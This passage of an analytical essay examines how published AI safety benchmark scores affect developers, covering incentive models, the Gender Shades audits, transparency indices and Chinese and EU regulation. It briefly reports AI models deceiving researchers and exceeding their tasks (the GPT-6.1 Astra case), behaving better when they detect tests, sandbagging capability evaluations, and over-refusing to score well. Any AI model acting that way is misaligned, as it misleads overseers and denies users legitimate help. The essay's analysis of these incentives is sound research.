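A published score can also change how a developer divides its safety work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces this problem with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure. The paper also mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to students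 to improve her performance rating. An AI developer would be doing the equivalent if it trained a model on the test questions.

Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to spend on safety. It spends $m$ units on behaviour that a benchmark measures, such as responses to single messages, and $u$ units on behaviour that it doesn't, such as responses in long conversations. Let total safety be

$$\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{u}, \qquad m + u = 10$$

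Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before. An even split gives the highest total safety, $2\sqrt{5} \approx 4.47$, and a benchmark score of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. If the developer moves all its effort to the measured behaviour, the score rises 41% to $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, but total safety falls 29% to the same value. Customers who see only the score would think the model had become much safer.

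A smaller shift does less damage. With eight units on measured behaviour and two on the rest, the score is 26% higher than under an even split, and total safety is only 5% lower. The developer might also put more effort into safety overall in the hope of a better score. Two extra units on measured behaviour would raise total safety to 4.58, slightly above where it started. But if the developer had abandoned unmeasured behaviour, it would need to double its total effort to twenty units to get back to 4.47. Whether publishing scores makes models safer in this example therefore depends on how much new effort it attracts and how much existing effort it shifts to measured behaviour.

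Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless when the builder does none of the unmeasured work, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time, because any bonus would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed.

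This result assumes that the builder can move effort freely from one task to another and will do some good work without a bonus. It doesn't hold for every pair of tasks. If practice at the measured task makes the other easier, the case for rewarding the measured task is stronger. For example, training a model to handle single messages about self-harm might also help it in long conversations, in which case a score on single messages would encourage useful work on both. But the two behaviours might be largely unrelated, and only experiments can show which is true.

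Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI developer could set benchmark targets for one team and let a second team work on everything else. This would protect the second team's time, but the executives who set both budgets would still be selling to customers who see only the first team's results.

### When one kind of safety harms another

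In the multitask model, one kind of safety suffers because effort is limited, but some techniques also have side effects that extra effort may not remove. Stanford HAI describes experiments by Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), who trained models on four sets of face images and tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time. Adding noise during training made it harder to identify the people in the data, but it also reduced fairness and explainability and cut accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. Attempts to make the models fairer succeeded only on the set with the greatest demographic imbalance, and they reduced explainability and robustness on all four.

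Wasif and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict when several hospitals trained a shared model to recognise Alzheimer's disease without sharing their scans. Stronger privacy protection lowered the model's accuracy by 14.8 percentage points. The harm was greater at hospitals with less data, where missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%. Two methods based on encryption kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power.

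If a developer published only a privacy score for such a model, it would have a reason to raise the score by adding more noise, even if diagnoses got worse and patients were worse off as a result. Publishing the model's accuracy at each hospital alongside the score would reveal the problem.

Stanford HAI concludes that improving one dimension of responsible AI tends to worsen another, but its own examples show that the loss can be small. In experiments on face images, more varied training data improved robustness, explainability and accuracy, and reduced privacy and fairness only slightly.

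Evidence about chatbots is weaker. Cecchini and colleagues (2024) scored 11 language models and found that GPT-4 led on robustness and accuracy, while Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic text, with a score of 0.98 out of 1. Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 on avoiding toxic text. These models came from different companies and differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show that making a model more robust makes it more toxic. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the studies it describes cover specific tasks, not general-purpose systems.

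### Benchmarks that wear out

A score gives developers little reason to improve once it no longer separates good models from better ones. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a collection of tests that includes BBQ.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build a model of this decline. They write a benchmark score as

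$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{B}$$

where $q$ is the model's true quality, which can include safety, $\xi$ is systematic bias, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $B$ is the benchmark's validity. A question adds to validity if its difficulty is close to the limit of what leading models can do. A question that every model gets right adds little, as does one that every model gets wrong. Validity also falls when test questions leak into training data or developers learn to prepare for them. As models improve, someone has to keep writing harder questions, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises ever faster because few experts can write them.

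A standard statistical result shows what this does to incentives. Suppose true safety varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 points, and noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 2.5. If both follow normal distributions and there is no bias, a careful reader should give a score a weight of

$$\frac{5^2}{5^2 + 2.5^2} = 0.8$$

A developer that makes its model 10 points safer will then gain 8 points, on average, in the reader's estimate. If $B$ halves, the noise doubles and the gain falls to 5 points. If $B$ halves again, the gain falls to 2 points, and the developer may decide that the work isn't worth doing. A reader who hasn't noticed the decline in $B$ would still give 8 points, but would also reward many scores that were high by chance.

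Esposito and Zhang expect too little investment in good benchmarks, because whoever builds one pays the full cost and receives only part of the benefit. They also expect developers to try to influence which questions a benchmark includes, and to try harder when more money or regulation depends on the score. Baack and colleagues report 36 cases of developers using benchmarks they had helped to create, which shows that developers have the opportunity to exert this influence, but not that any of them abused it.

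Esposito and Zhang distinguish two kinds of openness that people often treat as one. Publishing the questions makes a test easier to repeat but also easier to train for. Publishing the procedures, such as who writes the questions and when old ones are retired, makes the organisation behind the benchmark more accountable without giving away answers. They therefore favour keeping the questions secret and making the procedures public.

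Esposito and Zhang's recommendation to keep benchmark questions private and procedures open is sensible, but their mathematics supports it less than it seems to. They assume that exposing questions speeds up a benchmark's decline and that open procedures help to renew it, so their analysis could hardly have led to any other recommendation. Their result about declining precision also covers only noise and holds bias fixed, although bias is what would make a developer's AI model look safer than it is.

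In data from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation, workers usually earned more per hour than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This is decent evidence that people who can do difficult evaluation work are scarce, but it doesn't show that developers influence benchmarks or that anyone invests too little in them.

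### Warnings that speed up rivals

Tests of dangerous capabilities create a different incentive, because a result that shows danger can also show technical progress. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and analyses when such a warning might lead a competitor to work faster.

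In Ding's model, a developer has verifiable evidence that its AI is dangerous and can either publish a warning or stay silent. A warning lets others take precautions, such as repairing software, which lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. But a rival may take the warning as a sign that the developer is ahead and speed up its own research, which raises that chance.

In Ding's numerical example, 70% of developers with evidence of a danger are technically advanced. Once the danger is confirmed, accelerating lowers a rival's payoff by 6 but adds 10 if the developer is advanced. The rival therefore expects to gain by accelerating if it thinks the chance that the developer is advanced is above 60%. If every developer with evidence had to publish it, that chance would be 70% and the rival would always accelerate.

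When warnings are voluntary, advanced developers stay silent more often than others because they have more to lose (3 points versus 1), so a warning is weaker evidence of progress. If the rival accelerated after every warning, so many advanced developers would stay silent that accelerating would no longer benefit it. In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after only some warnings, and exactly 60% of the developers that publish one are advanced.

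A larger reward for warnings changes this balance. The reward in the model includes the developer's own benefit from a lower accident risk, plus any outside payment or favourable publicity:

| | Reward of 4 | Reward of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers that publish their evidence | 18% | 33% |
| Other developers that publish their evidence | 28% | 50% |
| Warnings that come from advanced developers | 60% | 61% |
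| Warnings after which the rival accelerates | 61% | 100% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 |

The larger reward produces more warnings but makes an accident more likely. Someone who studied only the published warnings would miss the added risk, because the share of warnings from advanced developers barely changes. The effects on risk are small compared with the example's overall accident probability of 3.6%. The inputs are invented, so only the direction of the effects is informative.

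Ding also considers a confidential channel that reaches people who can take precautions but not the rival. In the example with a reward of 4, adding this channel cuts the share of public warnings after which the rival accelerates from 61% to 8%. Advanced developers can now avoid the rival's attention with little sacrifice, so some of them switch to the confidential channel even when the risk of acceleration is modest. The reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, to 0.16 percentage points. Ding assumes that the rival never sees the confidential reports.

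In this model, warnings always reduce accident risk if developers receive no outside reward. The developer would also suffer from an accident, so it wouldn't publish a warning if the expected harm from a faster rival outweighed the benefit of precautions. Warnings may not reduce risk if they bring the developer favourable publicity, or if they protect its own users while the faster race endangers other people.

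The model leaves out the capability results that developers may publish alongside a warning. In the model, the rival has to infer from the warning alone how advanced the developer is, but Anthropic's April announcement included a summary of capability scores, which gave rivals much better information. Ding's argument also requires that the rival can still catch up. If the developer is too far ahead, news of its progress discourages the rival.

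### Predictions that evidence could refute

If buyers reward safety, a developer that publishes a better score should gain customers or be able to charge more, provided the score is reliable. The gain should be larger when the score measures failures that cost the buyer money than when it measures misuse that harms other people. If neither sales nor prices responded to new scores, that would mean buyers in that market don't reward safety.

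Full unravelling predicts that nearly all developers will publish their results on tests that are cheap, well known and easy to verify. Many scores on shared safety benchmarks are missing, which is already evidence against it unless the missing tests were costly or the developers never ran them. The weaker versions predict that models with missing scores will do worse on average when outsiders run the same test. Researchers could investigate why developers withhold scores by telling customers how models with missing scores usually perform. This should lead more developers to publish if customers had been too trusting, but make little difference if the cost of publishing was the obstacle.

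The multitask model predicts that when a score becomes important to customers, the behaviour it measures will improve faster than similar behaviour it doesn't measure. In the harmful case, the unmeasured behaviour will end up worse than it would have been without the score. Researchers could look for this with tests that developers don't know about. If results on those tests improved as quickly as the published scores, developers probably weren't neglecting unmeasured safety.

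Esposito and Zhang's model predicts that as a public benchmark ages, its scores will become worse at forecasting how AI systems do on fresh questions, and that this decline will be slower for benchmarks whose questions stay secret. If both kinds declined at the same rate, that would undermine the case for secrecy.

Ding's model predicts that larger rewards will lead to more warnings and make rivals more likely to accelerate after each one, until they accelerate every time. If warnings increased but rivals became no more likely to accelerate after each one, that would count against the model, unless rivals were already accelerating every time. Ding notes that a test would have to compare a rival's actions with its plans before the warning, and separate faster capability research from purely defensive work. Outsiders rarely see those plans, and with so few leading developers, collecting enough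 warnings for a convincing test could take years.

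## Has publishing results changed what developers do?

The best evidence that published test results can change AI products comes from face analysis software. In early 2018, two researchers published error rates for products from three companies, and by that August all three products were much more accurate for the group with the highest error rates. However, those results were unfavourable and came from outsiders. There is much weaker evidence that products change when developers publish favourable safety scores for their own models.

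### Naming three companies

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii (a Chinese firm whose product is called Face++) classify faces as male or female. Lighter-skinned faces made up 79.6% of one existing test set and 86.2% of another, so a product could do well on both and still fail for many people. Buolamwini and Gebru put together a more balanced set of over 1,200 photographs.

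No product misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. Two of the products misclassified nearly half of the women with the darkest skin, which is little better than random guessing.

The researchers sent their paper to the companies in December 2017, with the company names left out. In February 2018 they published the names, and the *New York Times* covered the results. Naming several competitors at once put extra pressure on each, because a rival might fix the problem first and advertise it.

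Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs, which nobody had given to the companies in the meantime. They also tested Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, neither of which had been part of the first study. In this table, the gap is the difference in error rates between the group with the most errors and the group with the fewest:

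| Company | Named in 2018? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

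Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies, although IBM's product still misclassified about 17% of them.

### Was it the publicity?

Estimating the effect of naming a company would mean subtracting the improvement at unnamed companies from the improvement at named ones. That isn't possible here because there are no 2017 results for the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos. If their gaps had been about 49 and 40 points that year, both would have improved as much as IBM despite not being named. A 49-point gap would mean Amazon's product did no better than chance for darker-skinned women. This seems unlikely, since none of the three products in the first study had an error rate above 35% for that group, but it can't be ruled out.

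Accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women, but that doesn't show whether the companies were responding to the study either. One would expect the same pattern if face analysis was improving in general, because products that already classified over 99% of lighter-skinned men correctly had little room to improve for that group.

Kairos is also an imperfect comparison. Raji and Buolamwini chose it because it had engaged publicly with the first study, so it had probably felt some of the same pressure as the named companies. If so, comparing them with Kairos would make the effect of publicity look smaller than it was.

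The companies' own accounts differ. In June 2018, Microsoft announced an update to address "recent concerns" about skin tone and gender, and its announcement linked to the *Gender Shades* project. The company said it had expanded its training and test data, collected new images with skin tone, gender and age in mind, and improved the classifier. This is good evidence that the study influenced Microsoft, or at least that Microsoft wanted customers to know it had dealt with the problem.

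IBM was more guarded. One of its chief architects, Ruchir Puri, told MIT Media Lab in February 2018 that the company had worked on its new model for eight or nine months and that it "isn't specifically a response to her paper". By his account, IBM started in mid-2017, about half a year before it received the paper. Puri added that IBM had addressed the questions Buolamwini raised, including her benchmark. His dates are plausible because large models take time to build, though a company has some reason to deny that bad publicity made it act.

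Megvii said little in English. It released its new version one day after Microsoft's, which is too soon for a reply to Microsoft but is consistent with both companies responding to the same study. Publication probably sped up these improvements and affected which errors the companies worked on. How much of the improvement would have happened anyway is unknown.

IBM also published a favourable result from its own version of the test, an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with 16.97% in the August retest. IBM had counted only the answers in which its product was more than 99% confident, whereas the retest counted every answer. Both figures may be accurate, but a customer who used all of the answers would see nearly five times as many errors as IBM reported. The poor score in the earlier outside test had probably helped to improve the product, but customers still needed an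 outside test to find out how much it had improved.

### Improvement on one task

The products in these studies do more than classify gender, so a company could fix the task that outsiders had tested and leave the rest alone. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, checked for this in October 2019. They used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of lighter or darker skin and male or female, to test five tasks. Outsiders had by then published gender results for Microsoft and Amazon, but no earlier audit had included the third company, Clarifai. These are the gaps in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups that each product served best and worst:

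| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Estimating age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Finding the face in a picture | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The gender row strengthens the case that publicity works. Amazon had a gap of 31.4 points in August 2018, when it was one of the unnamed companies. Raji and Buolamwini then published that result, Amazon released a new version, and within a year or so its gap was half a point. The later test used different photographs, and its celebrity portraits might be easier, but Clarifai's gap of 19 points on them suggests that they weren't easy for every product.

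Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks that the audits cover. The age results fit this, and so does the theory that people neglect work that nobody measures. But there were no earlier age results to compare them with, so the gaps might have been shrinking, growing or staying the same. Estimating age is also much harder than classifying gender. Clarifai's gap was smaller partly because its accuracy was low for everyone, at 55% overall. Microsoft and Amazon had smaller gaps than Clarifai at naming celebrities, a task for which nobody had published such results before. The results do show that a small gap on gender doesn't guarantee a small gap on other tasks. Assuming that it does is the mistake a customer would be most likely to make.

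Improving a score can also do harm. IBM collected a more varied set of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. A published score also gives companies a reason to improve at a task even if the task isn't worth doing. Raji and colleagues question whether companies should be perfecting gender classification at all, since it excludes transgender and non-binary people even when it works as intended.

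The study's influence went beyond improving scores. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), which examines why organisations abandon algorithms, reports that many organisations cited *Gender Shades* when they suspended the sale or use of face recognition. In June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon paused sales to the police even though they had nearly closed their gaps on gender. Those decisions came during widespread protests over racial equality, so it is hard to say how much the study contributed.

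### Surgeons and diesel cars

A well-known case from medicine shows what can go wrong when people know that others will judge them by a score. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. Dranove and colleagues (2003) compared the two states with others and found signs that doctors and hospitals had avoided operating on the sickest patients. Some patients also ended up at hospitals better suited to them, but on balance the sickest had worse outcomes.

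An AI developer can't avoid the hard questions in a fixed benchmark, but it can train a model to refuse people who ask similar ones. A model that refuses any question about overdoses will do well on a test of harmful requests, but a nurse who asks it about the lethal dose of a common painkiller will have to look elsewhere. The comparison with surgeons works less well for reporting. The states published death rates for every surgeon with enough cases and tried to adjust for how ill the patients were, whereas an AI developer chooses most of its own safety tests and can leave out the results. Surgical death rates also measure real outcomes, while most safety scores only count answers to test questions.

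Volkswagen went further and cheated on official emissions tests. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the company's diesel cars detected when they were being tested and switched on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

AI models can also recognise tests, as Anthropic and others have found. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to detect the test, but a language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. So if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, that isn't evidence that its developer cheated. Cars are also easier to check, because an engineer can attach a meter to the exhaust pipe and drive, while there is no similar meter for the harm a chatbot does across millions of private conversations.

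### Rating whole companies

Other researchers have tried to change companies' behaviour by rating the companies instead of their products. One such rating, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, seemed to work well at first. Its average score rose by 21 points between October 2023 and May 2024, and all eight companies rated both times improved, by 19 points on average. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the index probably contributed to these improvements.

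Much of the rise came from previously unpublished information that companies included in their reports for the 2024 edition. This information added 14.2 points on average. Without it, the 2024 average would have been about 44, seven points higher than the year before. The index still prompted these new disclosures. AI21 Labs, for example, published the first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process and gained 50 points, whereas OpenAI gained one.

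Bommasani and colleagues also borrowed an idea from *Actionable Auditing* and compared companies that already had a rating with companies new to the index. In 2024, the previously rated companies were ahead by only one point. The gap should have been much larger if the first rating had pushed companies to disclose more.

This is weak evidence against an effect, because the two groups weren't alike. Three of the six new companies had released their models openly, compared with three of the eight others, and open developers tend to score higher. The new companies had also had months to read the 100 indicators and see how others had scored. Only 14 of the 19 companies the researchers approached took part. Cohere and Inflection, both rated in 2023, declined, so the 2024 results leave out two companies on which the first rating may have had no effect or an unwelcome one.

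Companies also tended to disclose what was easiest. Twelve of the 14 described their models' risks, but only five reported evaluations of unintentional harm, such as bias, and only four reported evaluations of intentional misuse. A company can therefore raise its transparency score considerably without publishing any safety results.

The 2025 edition makes a lasting effect look less likely. According to Wan and colleagues, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 among the six companies in all three editions. By 2025 they were last and second to last, while AI21 Labs had risen from 25 points to 66.

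Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies try to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Their evidence is that five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle of the 2025 table. The explanation is plausible for those five, but xAI and Midjourney each scored 14 and apparently tolerated a low score. Customers may influence developers more than rank does. The three highest scorers in 2025 sell mainly to other businesses, and some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in the 2024 edition because customers were asking about transparency.

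A similar index outside AI provides somewhat better evidence. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Kogen of the Ranking Digital Rights Index, which ranked 26 technology and telecommunications companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the index's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had a clear influence. Such interviews can reveal why a company changed a policy, which a score can't, but people may give an index too much credit when a researcher asks them about it.

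Safety ratings raise the same problems. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades AI companies on their safety practices, and a company could raise its grade by becoming more careful or by answering the graders' questions more fully. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare what the company did before and after it was graded, and check whether ungraded companies had changed as well.

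### What benchmark builders see

Few safety benchmarks get nearly as much publicity as *Gender Shades*. Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark builders between November 2025 and January 2026. One, who had worked on evaluation for more than ten years, saw no clear consequence of a good or bad score, except that a company could say "oh, my product is okay". This person thought companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign. Another had found many benchmarks "quite lacking" and worried that they could give developers a false sense of safety.

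A third person had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any developer had used it. They had planned to keep improving it, but lost the incentive when no feedback came. Only one of the five, the most experienced, regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it. This person estimates an expiry date for each dataset because new models soon learn the published questions. If nobody acts on a benchmark's results, its builders have little reason to maintain it, and an outdated benchmark is even less likely to influence anyone.

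The industry participants did say that safety tests inform important decisions, but they meant internal tests, which draw on red-teaming, records of how people use a product, and user feedback. They contrasted these with the static benchmarks that researchers publish. Staff can change internal tests whenever users or attackers do something new. But outsiders rarely see these tests, so a good result puts no pressure on rivals.

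Five people can't show how common any of this is. Li and colleagues found them mainly through their own contacts and social media, and acknowledge that participants may have wanted to appear competent. Those who named a subject worked on topics like bias, toxicity and mental health, not weapons or hacking, where a bad result might have more serious consequences. People who build benchmarks may also be absent when executives decide on a release. Still, the participants' accounts agree with the interviews by Reuel and colleagues, in which a company employee said evaluations often go ahead only for business or legal reasons.

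The interviews are also compatible with the results from face analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru tested competing products on the same photographs, named the companies and explained the failures in plain language. A company that scores itself on a benchmark its rivals don't use faces much less pressure, since it can keep a poor result private and its rivals don't have to match a good one.

### A release that tests stopped

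Even unpublished test results can have serious consequences. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

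This is good evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can influence what it releases. People expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, so cancelling it probably hurt OpenAI. It hurt less than it might have, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and still had a new model to sell. A company whose only competitive model had failed might have decided differently.

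The case provides much less evidence about the effect of publication, because OpenAI based its decision on internal results and the public heard about them afterwards. The decision has at least two possible explanations. OpenAI may have feared that the model would harm customers and embarrass the company, in which case it would have cancelled the launch even if nobody ever published safety results. Or it may have expected that a system card containing these results would drive customers away, in which case the practice of publishing cards influenced the decision even though this card never appeared. Nothing that OpenAI is reported to have said supports the second explanation over the first.

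Internal records might help to show whether publication influenced a decision to cancel a model or the tests alone were enough. If staff had discussed how the results would look in a system card, or had compared them with those in a rival's card, that would be evidence that publication played a part. If they had discussed only what the model might do to customers' files and accounts, the tests alone would seem to have been enough. The same question arises for less drastic decisions, such as Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to the general release of Mythos 5.1.

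Cancelling a model also adds to reporting bias, because a model that is never released usually has no system card. In this case the card is missing because the developer was strict, but readers who see only published cards can't tell a strict developer from one that tests leniently.

### Do investors reward safety?

Published results could also affect developers through the people who fund them. Between September 2025 and February 2026, the investor network Reframe Venture and two partner organisations surveyed 56 venture capital investors, who mostly back young companies (Fehlinger, 2026, *Pioneering VC Survey*). Of those who responded, 73% believed that companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. Among investors with more than five years of experience, the figure was 83%.

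Far fewer felt able to judge those practices. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that 27% thought their firm had expertise on the subject, and only 14%, about eight people out of 56, rated their ability to assess the risks as good. The organisers write in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* that investors are struggling to bring responsible AI into their decisions.

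Papakonstantinou and colleagues see this as another lemons problem, since investors can't price what they can't evaluate. They add that a company publishing an honest system card can reveal its weaknesses to regulators, competitors and potential plaintiffs, while a company that publishes nothing avoids this. They propose independent certification. The argument makes sense, but the paper comes from an organisation called the Digital Trust Council and was written to make the case for certification. The survey also doesn't show that investors would pay more for a certified company.

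The survey's 56 investors also probably weren't a random sample, since the organisers promote responsible AI and the investors who answer such a survey are likely to be interested in it. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error on the 73% would be about 12 points either way. The survey asked what investors believe about a company's practices in general. It didn't ask about benchmark scores or where they put their money, and an investor who believes responsible companies do better could still choose the start-up that is growing fastest.

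A better test would use investment decisions. Researchers could show investors pairs of start-ups that are similar except that one has a better safety result, and ask which they would fund and at what price. They could then ask again after briefly explaining what the result means. If investors offered more for the safer company only after the explanation, the obstacle would be a lack of expertise. If the explanation made no difference, they probably value safety less than they said in the survey.

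## How far do regulators rely on benchmark scores?

Regulators use benchmark scores but seldom base a decision on a score alone. The clearest exception is China, where a national standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of listed risks. The European Union and the American states that regulate advanced models mostly treat scores as one kind of evidence among several.

A law can use a benchmark score in four ways. It can set a minimum score that a model must reach before the public can use the model. It can treat the score as evidence in a risk assessment, alongside other findings. It can impose extra duties and closer supervision on models that score above a certain level. It can also treat the score as a public claim, which the authorities may punish if it misleads people.

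The damage from a wrong score depends on how the score is used. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 97% of harmful requests when the true figure is 90%. If models must score at least 95% to be sold, this one goes on sale when it shouldn't. If the score is part of a risk assessment, red-teaming may expose the error before release. If extra duties apply to models that score below 95%, the developer avoids them. If the developer advertised the 97%, the false figure may itself break the law.

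### China's pass mark

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) in April 2025, and it took effect that November. It covers services that generate text, images or other content for the public. At least 90% of a model's sampled output must contain none of 31 listed risks, which range from political content that the state prohibits to discrimination. Developers also can't use a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

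The standard describes a safety test bank as a set of questions that can make the model produce risky output, so a model should do better in everyday use than on the test. The 90% therefore doesn't mean that one in ten ordinary answers may be unsafe.

The website Tech Jack Solutions summarises the other numerical requirements. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 legitimate questions. Testers put 300 questions from each of these two banks to the model, which must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of the legitimate ones.

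The limit on wrongful refusals is a sensible safeguard against models scoring well by refusing too much. The standard requires models to answer every question that isn't obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain prohibited content.

However, a model can reach a pass mark by luck if it is tested on only a sample of questions. To refuse 95% of 300 questions, a model must refuse 285. A model that would refuse only 93% in the long run has about a one-in-ten chance of doing so, if its answers are independent. If the developer could test it five times, with a new sample each time, the chance of passing at least once would be about 40%. A regulator could prevent this by counting only the first attempt.

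The standard is also recommended, not compulsory, as the "T" in its official number, GB/T 45654-2025, indicates. Its practical force comes from the approval process, where it supports the filing and registration of AI services. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, a 2024 predecessor set the standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of China's rules on generative AI. A provider that ignored the current standard would presumably have to satisfy the authorities in some other way.

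Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation of the standard in May 2026, is unsure how enforceable the stricter measures are because Chinese developers compete so fiercely. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei are among the organisations that helped draft the standard. They know what is feasible to test, but they also had reason to prefer a pass mark their own models could reach. Esposito and Zhang expect this kind of influence when regulation depends on a score, though there is no evidence here that the companies weakened the test.

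### When a model needs closer supervision

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", such as large-scale cyberattacks or a loss of human control over AI. Under the current wording of the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Developers and regulators are to judge this with technical tools, including "indicators and benchmarks", but Article 51 doesn't name a benchmark or set a score.

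The only number in Article 51 concerns computing power. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, which are basic calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates this total from the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training:

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

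This estimate doesn't require testing the model. It puts a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, and the same model trained on 17 trillion tokens just above it.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the model's size, training data and computing power. They also include benchmarks and evaluations, as Vanschoren notes in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre. The Commission may add benchmarks to the rules later. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the law's explanatory text, these benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks.

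When a high capability score triggers extra duties, the developer benefits from a low score, which reverses the usual incentive. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that people can program models to deliberately underperform on tests, a practice known as sandbagging. Sandbagging can't lower the amount of computing power used to train a model, but computing power is a cruder guide to danger and may miss a capable model trained with less of it.

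Vanschoren proposes combining capability scores with safety scores. Every general-purpose model would first take a fairly cheap capability test, along with checks for manipulation and loss of control. Developers would then run expensive safety tests only on models that passed a capability threshold or were meant for high-risk work. This would spare small developers most of the cost, but the results would depend heavily on where the thresholds were set. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10% of the tests in AILuminate, so a safety trigger at that level would apply to a large share of the market. A capability trigger and a test of dangerous knowledge might also measure largely the same thing, since Ren and colleagues found that scores on the two kinds of test are correlated.

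### Scores as evidence

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

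A developer that signs the Code must identify each systemic risk, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable before releasing a model. Benchmarks are one of several suggested methods, alongside red-teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The developer must also include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. Its final risk estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate".

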